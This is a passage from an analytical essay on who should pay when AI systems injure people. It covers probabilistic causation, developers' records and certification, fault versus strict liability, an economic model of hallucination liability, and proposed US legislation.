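Out of 100 objects, the poorer AI misses 30 and the better one would miss 10. Even if those 10 are all among the 30, the better AI would have found the other 20. The chance that it would have found an object the poorer AI missed is therefore at least two in three. That would meet the American standard of "more likely than not", but it might not satisfy a Japanese court, which requires a "high degree of probability".

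Victims do worse when the design is only slightly below standard. METI cites an example from the American scholar Mark Geistfeld in which cars collide three times in every 10,000 trips and a design defect causes one of those collisions. The chance that the defect caused any given victim's injury is one in three, so no victim can prove that it did. The manufacturer pays nothing, although it caused a third of the injuries.

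Some Japanese courts solved a similar problem in cases about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. They multiplied a victim's damages by the probability that the victim had the disease, which one court put at between 15% and 40%. If every victim in Geistfeld's example received a third of their losses, the manufacturer would pay for the harm it caused and no more. METI thinks these rulings have limited scope, partly because the probabilities are hard to estimate. But the study group did not entirely rule out the method, at least where statistics are the only evidence.

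AI often allows better evidence. If the inspection firm saved the X-ray image, an expert can run it through an AI that meets the required standard and see whether it finds the object. The method is less reliable for a driverless car, because other road users would have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre.

### Records and certificates

Records are most convincing when the developer made them before the accident and included the bad results.

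| What the developer needs to show | Useful record |
|---|---|
| It looked for this kind of danger | A dated hazard analysis that names the danger |
| The AI was accurate enough | Test results for each difficult condition, including failures |
| It had good reason to leave out a safeguard | The costs and risks it compared at the time |
| It had tested the version that failed | The version number and the saved input |
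| It responded to known faults | Complaints, with the dates and results of each investigation |

Saving the inputs is often cheap. A million X-ray images at two megabytes each take up two terabytes, which cost about $500 a year to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. A contractor that deletes its images after a week to save that money would find it hard to show later what input the AI received. Keeping images of people for years intrudes on their privacy, though, so a delivery robot might save only the minute around a collision, a sudden stop or conflicting readings from its sensors.

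Many companies also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. The organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct problems. A certificate is evidence that the organisation had an orderly way of doing these things. It also makes the organisation's records more believable, because staff kept them routinely.

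Like other risk-management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. A court should therefore treat a certificate of compliance as a reason to trust the developer's account of its process, and then look at the system's test results.

Standards for a specific kind of machine are more informative, because engineers can test the machine against them. METI thinks compliance with such standards may be important in deciding whether a robot is defective, though it says no detailed ones exist for the warehouse robot in its example. Under the European Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead to a presumption that the product was defective, but compliance does not create a presumption that it was safe.

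### When nobody was careless

Some victims will lose because the records show that the developer did everything it reasonably could. This leads to the main objection to judging developers by fault:

1. An AI that makes enough decisions will injure some people, however carefully its developers build it.
2. A developer that has taken every reasonable measure is not at fault for those injuries.
3. Under a fault rule, a developer that is not at fault pays nothing.
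4. The injured people therefore bear the cost of a system that benefits the developer and its customers.
5. Those who benefit from a known risk should pay for the injuries it causes.
6. A fault rule is therefore the wrong rule for these injuries.

The first three steps are sound. In the earlier inspection example, a developer can make every improvement the American cost-benefit formula requires and still expect its AI's misses to injure about 10 people a year, at a total cost of $100,000.

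The fourth step is true of only some victims. A consumer cut by a blade can claim against the company that sold the bag, and accident insurance covers an injured worker. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may have no such protection, so the objection is strongest for strangers injured by a machine in public.

The fifth step is a judgement about fairness. The inspection developer knows roughly how many people its AI will injure next year and can include the cost in its price. Spread over the 50 million bags that the AI checks each year, $100,000 comes to a fifth of a cent per bag, and there seems little reason for ten people to bear that cost instead. The usual objection is that people already live with blameless accidents. In English and American law, for example, a driver who hits someone despite taking proper care generally owes nothing. But an individual driver, unlike the developer,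 can hardly plan for an accident that may never happen.

### What strict liability would change

The alternative is to make the developer pay for every injury its AI causes, with or without fault. Ramakrishnan cites two American scholars, Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, who have defended versions of strict liability for advanced AI. Strict liability of this kind would go further than the European Directive, which removes the need to prove fault but still requires a defect. If an inspection AI is more accurate than any human inspector and still misses a blade, a court may well find no defect, and the victim would get nothing under the Directive either.

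Most member states with published laws or drafts also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. Covington reports that Germany, the Netherlands and seven others keep it, while Finland's draft does not include it. The defence should seldom help a developer with an error it has already measured.

Strict liability might not make the inspection developer any more careful. Even if the developer had to pay for all injuries, it would still decline the next improvement, because paying the victims is cheaper than making it. But the victims would then be compensated. Strict liability would improve safety mainly by encouraging precautions that a court would never hear about, such as an engineer's unpublished idea for a better camera, and by making developers think harder about how many machines to put on the street.

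Opponents reply that liability without fault would discourage innovation, which was one of the Hangzhou court's reasons for applying a fault rule to a chatbot. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar argument in the European Parliament in October 2026. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialists and Greens wanted liability rules back, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

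Van Sparrentak's comparison works for obvious defects but not for the errors that remain after a developer has done good work. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

The innovation argument is stronger when AI replaces something more dangerous. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year and are at fault in 700 cases, while a driverless fleet would injure 800. If the fleet's owner paid for all 800 and human drivers paid only for the 700, the safer system would result in more compensation. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. The simplest remedy would be to apply the same strict rule to human drivers. Otherwise, lawmakers could subsidise the safer system.

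Insurance is the usual answer to the fear that one large claim could ruin a small company. It works well for the inspection developer, since about ten separate injuries a year are predictable. It works less well when a faulty update makes every robot in a fleet dangerous, because many claims arrive at once. An insurer may exclude or cap such losses, and Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions. Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful unless developers with better test results pay lower premiums.

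Strict liability could make users careless as well. If the manufacturer paid for every collision in a warehouse, the warehouse company would have less reason to clean the robots' sensors. A court could let the manufacturer recover part of the money from a company that neglected the sensors. Somebody would still have to investigate who was careless, but the two businesses would argue about that after the victim had been compensated.

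Strict liability seems most suitable when narrow systems, such as delivery robots, physically injure bystanders. The developer can estimate those injuries and insure against them, and the victims had no say in the risk. The case is weaker for general-purpose models, whose uses are harder to predict.

### Should the developer or the operator pay?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) built an economic model of this choice in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In the model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The risky course is worth *V* to the expert, but with probability *q* it does harm *H* to someone else, in which case the expert also loses *d* in reputation.

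An AI advises the expert. With probability *ρ* it is reliable and gives the right advice. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right only half the time, by luck. The expert can pay *k* to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *ρ*, but the expert cannot see whether it has. Whoever is liable pays for all the harm, however careful they were.

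If the expert is liable, the expert checks the advice whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because customers who cannot see an improvement will not pay more for it.

If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest. The AI wrongly recommends the risky course with probability *q*(1 − *ρ*)/2, so raising *ρ* by a small amount Δ saves the developer

*qH*Δ/2

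in expected damages. If the expert checks the advice, only a share 1 − *m* of the hallucinations get through, and the saving falls to (1 − *m*)*qH*Δ/2. An expert who catches 80% of hallucinations therefore reduces the developer's incentive to a fifth of what it was. Liability for the developer can also make the expert reckless, since someone else will pay for the harm.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that, for high-risk activities, operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the operator to do checks that are worth their cost. In one illustration, they set *V* and *d* at 4, *H* at 20, *q* at 0.3, *m* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.2. Under their formulas, checking is then worthwhile if the AI's advice is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range the operator should ignore the AI, and above it checking costs more than it saves. Developer liability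 becomes the better rule at an accuracy somewhat below 95%. For low-risk activities, developer liability is always better.

They also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked the advice. This rule can lead operators to run wasteful checks mainly to shift liability to the developer, and the operator must be able to prove in court that it checked.

The model supports making developers of substitutive AI liable, because nobody checks the individual outputs. But the operator in the model only chooses and checks, whereas a real warehouse company also cleans sensors, trains workers and decides where the robots go. The model is therefore a reason to make the developer pay for inaccurate outputs, but it has little bearing on accidents caused by a badly run site. It also assumes that whoever is liable can afford to pay.

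One of its results is that if customers could see how accurate an AI was, they would pay more for a better one, and liability for the operator would then give both sides the right incentives. This gives lawmakers a good reason to make developers publish their test results, whichever rule a country adopts.

### American proposals in late 2026

In the United States, liability for AI injuries still depends mostly on ordinary state tort law. Ramakrishnan notes that Congress and state legislatures have begun to consider and pass statutes on developers' liability, mostly in response to harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. Stanciuc writes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

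Two Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability under federal law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law over careless design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, sponsored by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail.

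The RISE Act comes close to the arrangement that De Chiara and colleagues favour when accuracy is public, provided that developers publish enough for a doctor to judge how often the AI is wrong. It would do little for developers of delivery robots, because no professional stands between the robot and the person it hits. If Congress does not pass both bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, any bill not passed will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
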